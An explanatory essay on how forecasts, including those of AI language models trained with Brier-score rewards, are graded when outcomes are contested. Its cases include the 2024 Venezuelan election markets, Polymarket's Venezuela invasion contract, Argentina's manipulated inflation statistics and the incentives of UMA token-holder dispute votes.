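# Grading AI Predictions When the Outcome Is Politically Contested

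## How predictions are graded and how outcomes come to be contested

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 1 for how likely a forecaster thinks an event is. On forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, volunteers post these numbers and revise them as news comes in. On prediction markets such as Polymarket, people trade contracts that pay one dollar if the event happens and nothing if it does not, so the price works as the crowd's forecast. AI developers use the same questions to test language models and, more recently, to train them. In every case, somebody later establishes what happened and grades each forecast against it. The list of outcomes used for grading is the answer key, and the person, body, vote or program that decides what goes into it is the judge.

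People grading forecasts usually have no reason to think about who decides what happened. Political forecasts are harder to grade because informed people sometimes disagree, largely along political lines, about what happened in an election or a war, even long after the event. Evaluators then have to choose whose account to accept, and that choice can make a good forecaster score badly.

### The Brier score

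Each forecasting question has resolution criteria, which are written rules that define what counts as the event, the date by which it must happen, and usually the source used to settle the question. Polymarket attaches such a rule to every contract. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) describes the procedure: somebody proposes an outcome once it seems known, any participant can dispute the proposal during a challenge window, and holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA vote on disputed cases. This procedure always produces an answer, but the answer is not always correct. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) cites the 2024 World Blitz Chess Championship, which ended with two declared winners, Carlsen and Nepomniachtchi, although the market's design allowed only one of them to count as "True".

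Once a question has an answer, scoring is simple arithmetic. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no. In one test on past questions, a language model that could search only material published before 11 June 2026 gave a probability of 0.20 that Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of that month. Polymarket had already settled the question as no, so the model scored 0.20 squared, or 0.04. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, a fully confident wrong one scores 1, and always answering 50% scores 0.25, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) points out. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed the measure for weather forecasts, where outcomes such as rain were presumably easy to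 establish. It remarked that meteorologists had argued for over half a century about how to verify their forecasts, largely because they could not agree on a scale of goodness.

The Brier score owes its popularity to being a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that the answer will be yes with probability *q*, and reports *r*. The score they expect is

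$$q(1-r)^2 + (1-q)r^2 = (r-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The last term does not depend on the report. The term before it is zero when *r* equals *q* and positive otherwise, so any untruthful report worsens the forecaster's expected score. Many natural-looking scores lack this property. If evaluators used the absolute distance between forecast and outcome instead of the squared distance, a forecaster who believed 0.6 would do best by reporting 1. *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (Liu and Chen, 2018) gives the general definition that a score is strictly proper if the truthful report has a better expected score than every other report, under the forecaster's own beliefs.

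The same answer key can be used to test forecasters and to train models. In a test, the evaluator averages the scores and ranks the forecasters. In training by reinforcement learning, a program scores each of the model's forecasts and adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, used the negative Brier score as the reward for a 14-billion-parameter model. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a model trained partly on 2,000 settled Metaculus questions from 2024, also with the Brier score as reward. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, used settled Polymarket questions for both purposes. They trained a model on 2,113 questions, 40% of them about politics, and tested it on 265 later ones. The reward was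 one minus the Brier score. The Trump–Iran forecast above comes from their records.

This literature uses confident terms for outcomes. Afifi and colleagues call a market's resolution a "verified outcome", and the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes resolved events as a source of automated ground-truth labels. Ground truth is the answer an evaluator treats as true. In practice, it is some judge's record of the truth, and the difference between the two hardly matters for a question about an interest-rate decision.

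### Venezuela, July 2024

In Venezuela's presidential election of 28 July 2024, the incumbent, Nicolás Maduro, faced Edmundo González, a little-known diplomat standing for the united opposition. The fullest independent account is *Observation of the 2024 Presidential Election in Venezuela* by the Carter Center, an American organisation that the country's National Electoral Council had invited to observe. A few minutes after midnight, with 80% of the votes counted, the council declared Maduro the winner by 51.2% to 44.2%. It never published results by polling station, blaming a cyberattack for which it gave no evidence.

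Venezuela's voting machines print a results form at each polling station, and party agents can take copies home. The opposition collected these tally sheets from 81.7% of stations and put them online. They showed a clear win for González. The Carter Center watched the count at only seven stations, a tiny sample, but it saw party agents receive paper copies at all seven, so it knew that the opposition could have obtained the sheets the way it said it did. The turnout on the sheets (60%) also matched the electoral council's figure (59%). The Carter Center wrote of "the apparent falsification of the outcome". The economics paper *Information Asymmetries and Outside Options on Election Day* (Morales-Arilla and Partipilo Cornielles, 2026) also treats the declared result as fraud.

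An outcome can be contested even when the evidence strongly favors one side. In this case, nearly all the documents indicated one winner, but the official declaration named another, and the forecasting sites had to record a single name.

Polymarket's contract on Maduro was to pay out if he "wins", according to the full text preserved on Struct's *Will Nicolás Maduro win the 2024 Venezuela presidential election*. The main source for the result was "official information from Venezuela", but "a consensus of credible reporting will also suffice". The contract had no rule for when the two disagreed. According to the Spanish-language news site CriptoNoticias, about $6.1 million was bet on the election, and Polymarket first showed Maduro as the winner, then put that result under review, and finally settled in favor of González based on credible reports. Rekt's anonymous article *Hedging Bets* attributes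 the final decision to a vote of UMA token holders on 5 August.

*Ambiguity in Prediction Market Resolution is Still Harmful*, a forum post written as the dispute unfolded, describes the other two platforms' questions. Manifold, where people bet with play money, had a question that would resolve to whomever the council "declares as winner", which on that wording means Maduro. Metaculus had promised to go by "official results released by the National Electoral Council of Venezuela or other credible sources", and it resolved its question for Maduro. Polymarket's rule was worded almost the same way, naming both the official result and credible sources, but it produced the opposite answer.

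A forecaster who had given Maduro a probability of 0.8 would score 0.04 under the Metaculus answer key, which is very good, and 0.64 under Polymarket's, which is far worse than a coin flip.

The post's author wrote that nobody seriously believed Maduro had legitimately won. The author also thought that Metaculus had settled its question correctly given the wording, and would probably have settled Polymarket's contract for Maduro too, because that contract called the official source primary. These opinions are consistent, since the first is about the votes and the second is about how a judge bound by a particular rule should decide.

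### Forecasting the judge

The derivation above showed that a forecaster's best report is *q*, the probability that the answer will be yes. But the score uses the judge's answer, so a proper score rewards forecasters for reporting the probability that the judge will say yes. This equals the probability of the event only if the judge is always right.

The gap is easy to calculate. Let *p* be the forecaster's probability that the event happens. Let *a* be the probability that the judge says yes if it happened, and *b* the probability that the judge says yes if it did not. The judge can arrive at a yes by either route, so the best report is

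$$q = ap + b(1-p).$$

A forecaster in July 2024 might have given Maduro a 20% chance of getting the most votes, been sure that the council would declare him the winner if he did, and thought it 95% likely to do so if he did not. With *p* = 0.2, *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.95, the best report is 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.96. If the council's declaration decides the question, this forecaster should put a Maduro win at 96% while believing that he will probably lose the vote. Reporting the 20% chance that he gets the most votes would give a worse expected Brier score, about 0.62 instead of 0.04.

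Anyone who reads the 96% as a statement about the voters will be badly misled. In principle, a reader could calculate the belief from the report, since *p* = (*q* − *b*)/(*a* − *b*). But in this example, the whole range of beliefs about the votes, from certain defeat to certain victory, corresponds to reports between 0.95 and 1. A report of 0.96 means a belief of 20%, while a report of 0.97 means a belief of 40%. Almost all the skill that the score measures is skill at predicting the council.

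Something similar may have happened in the real market. Three days before the vote, MNI's *VENEZUELA-Maduro With 75% Probability Of Win According To Bettors* (2024) reported the odds in its title, while the Wilson Center's *Sunday's Election in Venezuela Could Oust Ruling Party* described polls that showed González with a comfortable lead. The bettors may have distrusted the polls, or they may have expected Maduro to lose the vote but still be declared the winner. A 20% belief that he would win the vote, with *a* = 1 and *b* a little under 0.7, also yields a price of 75%. The price alone doesn't show which explanation is correct.

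The trading after the vote is better evidence. By then the ballots were in and the council had declared its winner, yet *Ambiguity in Prediction Market Resolution is Still Harmful* and the comments under it record Maduro at 84%, then 63%, then 75%, then 57%, until the contract settled against him. One of the falls came around the time the United States government named González the winner. That statement was not official information from Venezuela. Traders may have learned something about the votes from it, but they surely also learned something about which way "credible reporting" was going to lean. Anyone who had reached 96% by studying the council scored 0.92, because the council's declaration did not decide how Polymarket settled the contract.

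How much this matters depends on the kind of mistakes a judge makes. If a judge gets one answer in a hundred wrong, in either direction, then *a* = 0.99 and *b* = 0.01, and a forecaster who believes 0.2 should report 0.206, a difference too small to notice. In the comments on the post, one reader guessed that between three and ten of Polymarket's thousand or so markets a year ended ambiguously, and another argued that traders with many positions could ignore such errors because they fall randomly on both sides. These are guesses by interested users, though they sound plausible for the platform as a whole. The author replied that ambiguity is concentrated in controversial cases, where a trusted record would be most valuable, and that markets settle cleanly mainly where everyone already agrees. If that is right, a low error rate across all questions is weak evidence that the political ones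 are judged accurately, and errors that consistently favour an incumbent do not cancel out.

Liu and Chen show that an evaluator who knows how often the judge errs in each direction can reweight the score to restore the incentive to report *p* itself. In the Venezuelan example, the score is unchanged when the judge says yes. When the judge says no, the evaluator takes twenty times the Brier score for a no and subtracts nineteen times the Brier score for a yes. A forecaster who reports 0.2 then scores 0.64 in 96 cases out of 100 and −11.36 in the other four. The average is 0.16, the same as the forecaster would expect from a judge who never errs.

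But these scores vary widely, and they vary more as *a* and *b* get closer together. When the two are equal, the verdict carries no information about the event, and no reweighting can help. The method also requires knowing *a* and *b*. To know *b* for the electoral council, an evaluator would have to know how often it declares the government's candidate the winner in elections that he lost, and the outcome is contested because people disagree about that.

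### Where the disputes come from

The Venezuelan case combines several problems that need different treatment. Wording is fully to blame for only one of them, though people tend to blame it when they encounter a bad settlement.

Some outcomes are contested because the question contains a vague word. Maduro had threatened to annex oil-rich land in neighbouring Guyana, and a user of Manifold's *Will Venezuela exercise de facto rule over any portion of Guyanese territory* asked what "Guyanese territory" meant. The question resolved to no, but if Venezuelan troops had moved a few kilometres into the disputed area, traders would have needed to know whose map counted and how much control amounts to rule. DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Sparks Outrage* covers a similar, later dispute among traders over whether the American seizure of Maduro was an "invasion". A careful author can prevent most of these disputes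 by defining terms in advance, which for the Guyana question would mean naming a map and a minimum period of control. Cases that nobody thought of will still sometimes arise, but the next question's definitions can cover them.

Missing evidence can leave even a clearly worded question without a dependable answer. The council claimed that a cyberattack had stopped it from publishing results. The word "cyberattack" is clear enough, but according to the Carter Center, the council cancelled three audits that could have checked whether the attack took place. A question's author can specify a default answer for such cases. Under Polymarket's contract, the answer on Maduro would be no if the election result was still unknown at the end of 2024. A default lets the platform settle the question, but it adds no information about what happened and has to favour one side, as Polymarket's would have by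 going against Maduro.

Sometimes the responsible body announces an outcome and many people do not believe it. This was the central problem in the Venezuelan dispute. The council gave definite figures, but GZERO Media's *US declares Edmundo González rightful winner of Venezuela election* reported that the European Union refused to recognise them without independent certification. A question's wording can specify which authority decides the outcome, as Manifold's rule did, and this can spare the platform a dispute over settlement, but it cannot make a distrusted authority trustworthy.

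Several question writers instead chose events that both camps could observe. Good Judgment Open's *Will Nicolás Maduro be inaugurated as President of Venezuela* (2024) depended on the swearing-in and resolved yes. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will Nicolás Maduro be president of Venezuela on 11 January 2025?* stipulated that he was already president "for the purposes of this question", whatever other countries thought of his legitimacy, and would remain so unless he left office, died or someone else was sworn in. Metaculus' *Will the Venezuelan electoral commission publish full results* set a deadline of 12 August 2024 and resolved no. In the formula, choosing an event that the judge can hardly get wrong brings *a* close to 1 and *b* close to 0. This made the questions easier to grade, but none of them covered who won the election. Later events have not settled that either. In early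 2026, with Maduro gone and Delcy Rodríguez in office, González and his allies still claimed the 2024 victory and still did not govern, as a later RAND Forecasting Initiative question noted.

The last kind of dispute comes from concepts that contain a value judgement. A Manifold question asks whether Venezuela's next presidential election will be "free and fair" and leaves the answer to named observers. Even if the electoral council published every tally sheet and everyone accepted the count, people could still disagree about fairness, because they would have to weigh an election's merits against its faults. The Carter Center found in 2024 that the voting machines were sound and that voters had a real choice, but also that the authorities had barred the opposition's chosen candidate, kept most emigrants off the rolls and tilted the media towards the president. How many such faults a fair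 election can have depends partly on what elections are for. A question's author can make it gradable by leaving that judgement to observers or by replacing it with something countable, such as the share of polling stations with published results. People who would have weighed the faults differently will still reject the answer, even if they understood the criteria.

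## Naming the deciding source in advance

The usual way to handle disputes over outcomes is to choose the deciding source before the event. The question's author names a source, such as an election authority, a statistics office or a news agency, and whatever it reports counts as the correct answer. Fortune (2024) reported that Polymarket promised to settle its contract on the 2024 US presidential election when the Associated Press, Fox and NBC had all called the race for the same candidate.

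Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract. Forecasters can read the criteria first, and they agree to the scoring method by entering a forecast. At that point nobody knows which side the rule will favour. After the event, anyone can check the verdict against the source, and the platform cannot change the standard to please a large trader or a political camp. If the platform instead decided what was fair after the event, forecasters would have to guess its future opinions. Two careful people could read the same question differently, and one would get a bad score through no fault of their own. Metaculus gives this as its reason for following the written text whenever it can.

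The best argument for naming the source in advance is that anyone who picks one after a contested election already knows each possible source's answer, so picking the source amounts to picking the answer. Even a mediocre source avoids this problem if it is chosen beforehand, so supporters of this approach do not have to believe that the source is always right.

### How question writers pin down an outcome

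Polymarket Guide's *Rules* gives an example that contains most of the standard parts, a contract on tariff revenue. According to its title, the contract is about whether tariffs will generate more than $250 billion in 2025. The rule defines this as customs duties collected in fiscal year 2025, according to the Treasury's annual financial report. If the Treasury has not published the figure by 28 February 2026, the answer is no. The American fiscal year ends in September, so the rule leaves out the last three months of 2025 and includes the last three of 2024. A trader who read only the title would have been forecasting a different quantity. Polymarket's *Resolution* warns users that the rules, rather than the title, determine the outcome.

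Prediction markets can settle the same event differently when their definitions differ. Traders bet about $57 million on whether the rapper Cardi B would "perform" at the 2026 Super Bowl halftime show, where she danced in the background without a microphone. According to the law firm Steptoe, Polymarket counted her presence as a performance. The rules of Kalshi, a rival market, excluded dancing without singing or playing an instrument. Kalshi could not establish whether she had sung, so it paid both sides at the last traded price, 26 cents for yes and 74 cents for no.

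Careful authors also plan for a source that fails. Metaculus tells them in its *Question writing and submission guidelines* to name a fallback source and to work out in advance how odd cases should resolve. The platform usually rejects questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to settle, which presumably steers authors towards sources that publish a plain number. If the fallback also fails, Metaculus can withdraw the question without scoring it. Since April 2023 it has resolved such questions as "Ambiguous" if nobody can tell what happened, and "annulled" them if the facts are clear but the question does not fit them. Polymarket can instead pay both sides 50 cents. Polymarket Guide's *Bad Market Descriptions* records that it did this with a contract on spending cuts after the website named in the rules changed its data during trading.

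Metaculus recommends checking a question's wording with the clairvoyance test, which it credits to the psychologist Philip Tetlock. The question writer imagines handing the question to someone who can see the whole future. If that person would still have to ask what the question means, it needs rewriting. "Will Country X be at war with Country Y?" fails because governments now seldom declare war and may call their fighting a "special military operation". "Will the US decline as a world power?" also fails. Metaculus suggests replacing it with several narrower questions, such as whether the United States will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's GDP rankings before 2050.

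A clairvoyant could answer the GDP question, but a reader might still wonder whether the country had declined. The test checks only that a question has a definite meaning, not that it captures what people wanted to know or that the source is honest. For example, "Will the government report inflation below 12%?" passes the test even if the government invents its figures.

Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* advises against questions that depend on a person or body saying particular words. Its examples of bad questions include when the loser of the 2020 US presidential election will concede and whether any federal body will conclude that COVID-19 came from a laboratory in Hubei. People under pressure to make such a statement tend to choose vague words, and forecasters then argue about whether the words count.

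### The contract on invading Venezuela

In September 2025, Polymarket opened a contract on whether the U.S. would invade Venezuela, with several deadlines. According to Accrue's *Will the U.S. invade Venezuela by...?*, a yes would pay out only if American forces began an offensive meant "to establish control over any portion of Venezuela". The deciding source was "a consensus of credible sources".

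On 3 January 2026, American special forces flew into Caracas by helicopter, seized President Nicolás Maduro and his wife, and took them out of the country. Quartz put the death toll at 75. President Trump said that the United States would "run" Venezuela. *Prediction Market Debate* (Rennison, 2026) reported that Polymarket added a note to the contract later that day. In it, Polymarket stated that Trump's remark, made while he also referred to talks with the Venezuelan government, did not "alone qualify the snatch-and-extract mission" as an invasion.

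The price of a yes fell below 5 cents. Traders had put more than $10.5 million into the contract, most of it on the 31 January deadline. They learned from the note that this raid would not count, but the note did not formally settle anything because that deadline was still open, as SAN's *What's an invasion?* pointed out. The January contract later settled at zero.

The traders who had bet on yes were furious. One wrote that nobody could carry out such a raid "without invading any point on Venezuelan territory". Another accused Polymarket of redefining words at will. A third complained that "everyone is calling it invasion", an objection with some merit, since the rule left the decision to credible sources. But those sources would have had to agree that the operation met the contract's definition, and a newspaper can use the word "invasion" without taking a view on whether Washington meant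 to control territory. SAN cited the Merriam-Webster dictionary against Polymarket, but the dictionary's definition, an army's incursion "for conquest or plunder", also depends on purpose.

The wording supports the ruling well. The troops came for one man and left with him. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a blog column on prediction markets, judged that the United States did not seem to be trying to establish control over territory, and classed the dispute among "honest cases of ambiguous rules". Traders who wanted to bet on any incursion had another contract. According to Accrue's *US forces in Venezuela by...?*, that contract required active American military personnel to physically enter Venezuela's land territory, and special forces counted. It resolved yes after the same raid, according to *Polymarket withholds payout on Venezuela invasion bet after US operation*. Polymarket also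 had no obvious financial motive, since such platforms do not typically bet in their own markets, according to a Financial Times report excerpted on Slashdot.

The ruling was probably right on the text, but the way Polymarket reached it is harder to defend. The process did not work the way naming a source in advance is supposed to. The rule depended on intent, which nobody can look up. The administration was asserting that it would control Venezuela's policymaking and oil industry, and the rule did not specify whether directing a government from outside amounts to control over a "portion" of the country. Even someone who had read every order in the Pentagon would have had to ask whether it did. The rule also left the verdict to credible sources, but Polymarket decided the question itself within a day and declined to comment on its decision.

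Under Polymarket's policy, clarifications "cannot change the fundamental intent of the question", but this limit is weak because Polymarket also decides what the intent was. The Polymarket Guide, an online handbook for traders, says the company may narrow a vague term "even if it goes against common assumptions".

More detailed rules would help, up to a point. *Systematizing Epistemics*, a forum post on how to resolve forecasts, distinguishes writing all the details upfront from stating principles and deciding the details when they come up. Naming a source in advance is meant to settle the details upfront, but some always have to be decided later. Astral Codex Ten's author has found that prediction-market staff obsess over finicky criteria, and thinks this is never enough because nobody can specify every possible state of the world. In June 2026 another dispute arose over whether an interim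 agreement between the United States and Iran met a contract's requirement of a "permanent" end to hostilities. The bets totaled $345 million (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*).

The two Venezuelan contracts show how using these answers to grade forecasts can mislead. A forecaster who foresaw the raid and gave both contracts a probability of 0.9 would have a Brier score of 0.01 on one and 0.81 on the other. The second score would be poor because the forecaster misread the rule, or how Polymarket would apply it, despite correctly predicting what the United States would do.

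### Sources that err, change or come under attack

Even a clear question with an honest source can resolve incorrectly. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a question about whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date, which required confirmation from the US Department of Defense. North Korea launched the missile, but the department never confirmed it, so the question resolved no. Some contracts make this risk explicit in their rules. One on further American strikes on Venezuela, preserved on Polymarket Explorer's *Another US strike on Venezuela by...?*, would resolve no if credible reporting had not confirmed a strike in time, even if confirmation came later.

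Sources also revise what they publish. Kalshi had promised to settle a contract on the size of the 2025 Oscars audience once a major news source published the number. The New York Times published a figure within minutes of the ceremony and a higher one the next day. Kalshi kept to the first figure, which satisfied the rule but was wrong.

Naming a source in advance stops the platform from manipulating the verdict, but it also gives other people a reason to interfere with the source. A Polymarket contract on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad relied on maps by the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group. Hours before the deadline, the map showed a Russian advance that had not happened. Polymarket resolved the contract yes, and the advance then disappeared from the map. The institute called the edit "unapproved" and dismissed a staff member, according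 to Astral Codex Ten. WNYC's *How prediction markets have found their way into American politics* describes how Emanuel Fabian, a journalist at The Times of Israel, received death threats from someone who wanted him to change a report that bets depended on.

Unless a question's author says otherwise, Metaculus assumes that the question is about the "true answer" and that the named source only approximates it. If its staff judge a source "defunct, obsolete, or inadequate", they try to replace it with an equivalent. This would help if the source were a doctored map. It works less well in politics, where the two camps may disagree about whether the source is adequate. It also gives staff back some of the discretion that naming a source in advance was supposed to remove.

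### Official statistics in Argentina and the United States

In January 2007, the Argentine government removed the official in charge of the consumer price index at INDEC, the national statistics institute. From then until 2013, INDEC reported annual inflation of roughly 7% to 11%. Argentine shoppers found these figures hard to believe. The government had an interest in keeping them low because it had issued bonds whose payments rose with the official index.

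In *Online and Official Price Indexes* (2013), the economist Alberto Cavallo compared official inflation figures with indexes he built from online prices at the largest supermarket in each of five Latin American countries, collected between October 2007 and March 2011. His index roughly matched official inflation in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela, but rose nearly three times as fast in Argentina. The matches in the other four countries make the Argentine result convincing, because they show that online supermarket prices do not generally rise faster than official indexes. They also show that a government's reputation is a poor guide to any particular statistic, since Venezuela's price index roughly matched independent data and its electoral council's later results would not have.

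Official confirmation came slowly. The International Monetary Fund censured Argentina over its data in February 2013, its first censure of any member. INDEC suspended the index after a new government took office in December 2015, and has since warned readers in its publications to treat figures from January 2007 to December 2015 with reservations.

A fallback clause would have been difficult to write. A clause that dropped INDEC once the International Monetary Fund censured it would have taken effect six years late. Private consultancies were the natural alternative, but the government fined several for publishing their own estimates. From 2011, opposition members of Congress published an average of those estimates on the consultancies' behalf, which made the replacement source look partisan as well.

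The American case is not equivalent to the previous one. On 1 August 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employers had added 73,000 jobs in July and cut its earlier estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000. President Trump dismissed the Bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day and alleged, without offering evidence, that the numbers were "rigged" to make him look bad. The Bureau attributed the revisions to late reports from employers and recalculated seasonal adjustments, the usual reasons for such changes. William Beach, whom Trump had appointed to the same post in his first term, called the dismissal groundless and said that commissioners see the figures only after the staff have finished them.

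Nobody showed that the Bureau had falsified anything. But the president had called the old figures false, which gave people who believed him a reason to distrust them, and after the dismissal his critics could worry that the next commissioner would hesitate to publish bad news. That worry about incentives is reasonable, but no independent index had shown the Bureau's figures to be false, as Cavallo's had shown INDEC's to be. Someone writing a question on American jobs still had good grounds to name the Bureau, but needed to say which release counted. The first estimate for June was 147,000 new jobs, and the estimate published in August was 14,000. The answer to whether employers had added more than 100,000 jobs in June would therefore have changed from yes to no within a month, without any dishonesty.

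### Forecasting the source on purpose

Defenders of named sources can reply that nothing went wrong in Argentina. A question that names INDEC is about what INDEC will publish. The forecasters knew this, and those who best predicted INDEC's figure earned the best scores. In terms of the earlier formula, they reported the probability that the judge would say yes.

This reply is sound when people need to know what the source will say. Metaculus gives the example of when the World Health Organization will announce that the COVID-19 pandemic has ended. Holders of Argentina's indexed bonds also needed to predict the official figure, because INDEC's number set their payments and they would have lost money by relying on even an excellent forecast of shop prices.

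But the reply relies on an agreement that only the forecasters made, and people who later read the scores may never see the resolution criteria. Suppose a question had asked whether Argentine inflation in 2010 would exceed 15%, according to INDEC. A forecaster who understood the country's prices and trusted its statisticians might have said 0.95. Another, who had never looked at a price but had noticed that INDEC's annual figures had stayed below 10% since the change of staff, might have said 0.02. INDEC reported about 11%, so the first would score 0.90 and the second almost zero. On a test of 100 questions, this one would separate their averages by 0.009, which is more than the gap between Metaculus's two methods of combining its users' forecasts, which scored 0.107 and 0.108 in 2021. Someone who wanted advice on what their wages would buy could easily pick the wrong forecaster by going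 with the better record.

The problem is worse when a source deteriorates partway through a series of questions. In 2005, a question on Argentine inflation "according to INDEC" fairly tested knowledge about prices, but in 2010 the same wording mostly tested knowledge of INDEC. A chart of someone's scores over those years would show no break.

Authors can easily reduce the confusion by naming the source in the question's title, as in "Will INDEC report inflation above 15%?" They can also ask a second question that relies on an independent measure, such as an index of online prices. If forecasters gave 3% to the official version and 95% to the independent one, readers would learn that they expected inflation above 15% but expected INDEC to report a lower figure. This works only if the author can identify an independent measure beforehand. In Venezuela in 2024, the opposition's tally sheets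 provided such a measure, but the author would have had to name them before anyone knew whether the opposition would manage to collect them.

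## Letting a vote decide

If a platform lets people vote on the outcome after the event, its question writers do not have to predict which evidence will turn up. No question writer had named the Venezuelan opposition's tally sheets in advance, but the UMA token holders who ruled on Polymarket's Maduro contract could still compare them with the electoral council's unsupported figures.

A vote should also be harder to capture than a single source. Polymarket's Myrnohrad contract settled wrongly because of one edit to one map. To force a wrong verdict in a vote, somebody would have to persuade or outvote a large number of people, most of them anonymous. A vote also takes the power to pick the winner away from the platform. Polymarket had a legal reason to want this when it moved to UMA in 2022. Chepkova (2026) explains in *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*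 that leaving disputes to outsiders strengthened the platform's argument that it was a decentralised offshore system beyond the reach of the American derivatives regulator. Kalshi, which that regulator supervises, settles disputes itself.

Supporters of UMA add that its voters lose money when they vote wrongly, so unlike people answering an opinion poll, they have a financial reason to be careful. How well this works depends on how the system identifies a wrong vote.

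### How UMA settles a dispute

Once a result seems known, anyone can propose an outcome by posting a bond, typically $750. According to Polymarket, others then have two hours to challenge the proposal by posting the same amount. If nobody does, the contract pays out according to the proposal, and the proposer gets the bond back with a small reward.

A first challenge only leads to a new proposal, so simple mistakes can be fixed without a vote. Such mistakes seem to be common. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Oracle Is Not Enough* that more than half of the challenges in their data concerned proposals made too early. If someone also challenges the second proposal, the case goes to UMA's token holders. They and the traders spend one or two days posting evidence and arguing on the chat platform Discord.

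Only holders who have staked their tokens, or locked them up with UMA, can vote. Each token counts as one vote. Voters have 24 hours to submit secret votes and another 24 hours to reveal them. An answer wins if it gets 65% of all staked tokens. If neither answer does, the vote moves to the next round. The losing side of the dispute forfeits its bond, part of which goes to the winning side. The procedure takes four to six days. Language models built to reproduce UMA's verdicts would need much less time.

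Token holders earn a regular reward for staking, however they vote. But those who vote for the losing answer, or do not vote, lose a small part of their stake, which UMA divides among those who voted for the winning answer. UMA's *DVM 2.0*, which describes the version released in 2023, sets this penalty at 0.1% of the stake for each losing or missed vote, with the option of changing it later.

### What the penalty rewards

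UMA has no independent record of the truth to check votes against, so a "wrong" vote is a vote for the losing answer. Suppose 80% of all staked tokens back the winning answer, and the other 20% back the losing one or aren't voted. Holders in the second group forfeit 0.1% of their stake to the winners, who hold four times as many tokens and so gain 0.025% each. A holder with 10,000 staked tokens would therefore gain 2.5 tokens by voting for the winning answer, and lose 10 by voting for the losing one or not voting.

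| The holder's vote | Yes wins | No wins |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | +2.5 tokens | −10 tokens |
| No | −10 tokens | +2.5 tokens |
| No vote | −10 tokens | −10 tokens |

These payoffs are the same whether or not the event happened, so a holder who cares only about tokens should vote for whichever answer seems more likely to win. If everyone expects the others to vote for a particular answer, true or false, voting for it pays best and that answer wins. Everyone voting for the truth and everyone voting for a falsehood are therefore both equilibria, meaning that no single voter can gain by switching.

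UMA relies on the economist Thomas Schelling's idea that people who want to coordinate but cannot talk to each other tend to choose the answer that stands out, because each expects the others to choose it too. The truth often stands out. If a basketball team won by twenty points, a voter has no reason to expect the others to say it lost. UMA's *The power of blind consensus* adds that secret voting makes collusion very difficult, because voters cannot see each other's votes until it is too late to copy them.

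A false answer can also stand out. Suppose news sites have announced a treaty that nobody has signed. A holder who has read the small print is 90% sure that the right answer is no, but thinks there is a 60% chance that yes will win because the other voters have only seen the headlines. Voting yes loses this holder 2.5 tokens on average, and voting no loses 5. The holder's confidence about the treaty affects the calculation only as a clue to what other people will think.

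Large holders can shift these expectations without persuading anyone about the facts. If someone with 25% of the staked tokens announces a no vote, no needs only 53% of the other voters' tokens to reach the 65% threshold, while yes needs 87% of them. Voters who want to avoid the penalty then have a reason to join the large holder. UMA's high threshold prevents a bare majority from imposing a false answer, but it also means that a holder with more than 35% of the tokens can block any answer, including the true one.

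In March 2026, traders put about $12 million into a Polymarket contract on whether Donald Trump would talk to Chinese president Xi Jinping that month. Trump told reporters that he had. Chinese state media, which often report such calls, never confirmed it. In a Barron's investigation, *Polymarket's Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes*, Devor (2026) found that the price of a yes rose to 96.5 cents on 29 March without any fresh news of a call. It apparently rose because a token holder with about 10% of the vote had announced a yes vote on Discord. Polymarket then published a note saying there was no consensus of credible reporting. Dozens of token holders switched their votes, and the contract settled as no.

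The voters in this case disagreed about evidence, and some may have found Polymarket's note convincing. Polymarket asks voters to take such notes into account. But a voter who only wanted to be on the winning side had just as good a reason to switch. Secret ballots did not prevent voters from switching for that reason, because the large holder could announce a vote and Polymarket could publish its opinion.

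Oxford Law Blogs (2026) makes a more general objection. If the right answer were obvious, the parties would usually settle without paying for a dispute, so many of the cases that reach a vote have no obvious answer. The premature proposals are an exception, since everyone can check a date, but a second proposal can correct most of those without a vote. If this is right, the vote is least dependable in the cases left for it to decide.

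UMA's final safeguard is the price of its token. If voters imposed a false verdict, people would lose trust in the system and the token would lose value. Holders could not sell their staked tokens immediately, because they have to wait a week to withdraw them. For a large holder, a fall in price matters far more than the penalty for a wrong vote. At the price of 51 cents that Devor reported in May 2026, someone with a million tokens would lose $510 for a wrong vote, but $51,000 if the price fell by a tenth. Liu and colleagues object that this loss is unrelated to how much a voter could gain from a particular contract. The safeguard is also less reliable in political disputes, because the price will fall only if enough people recognise the verdict as false, and when two camps disagree about what happened, one of them will think the voters got it right.

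### How often votes happen, and who votes

In *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy*, Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) assembled Polymarket's records up to September 2026 and counted 2,123,464 proposed outcomes and 4,334 disputes, about one dispute for every 490 proposals. Polymarket told Barron's that 0.21% of its markets went to a vote over twelve months, which is almost the same rate. At that rate, the 265 questions on which Afifi and colleagues tested their model would include about half a disputed question on average, which would hardly affect the model's score.

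Political contracts presumably attract more disputes than this average. A low dispute rate also does not show that the undisputed answers are correct, because somebody has to notice an error within two hours and risk $750 to dispute it.

The number of votes is growing along with the platform. Devor counted 354 in March 2026, more than three times as many as a year earlier. By mid-May, traders had disputed more than 1,150 contracts that year, more than in all of 2025.

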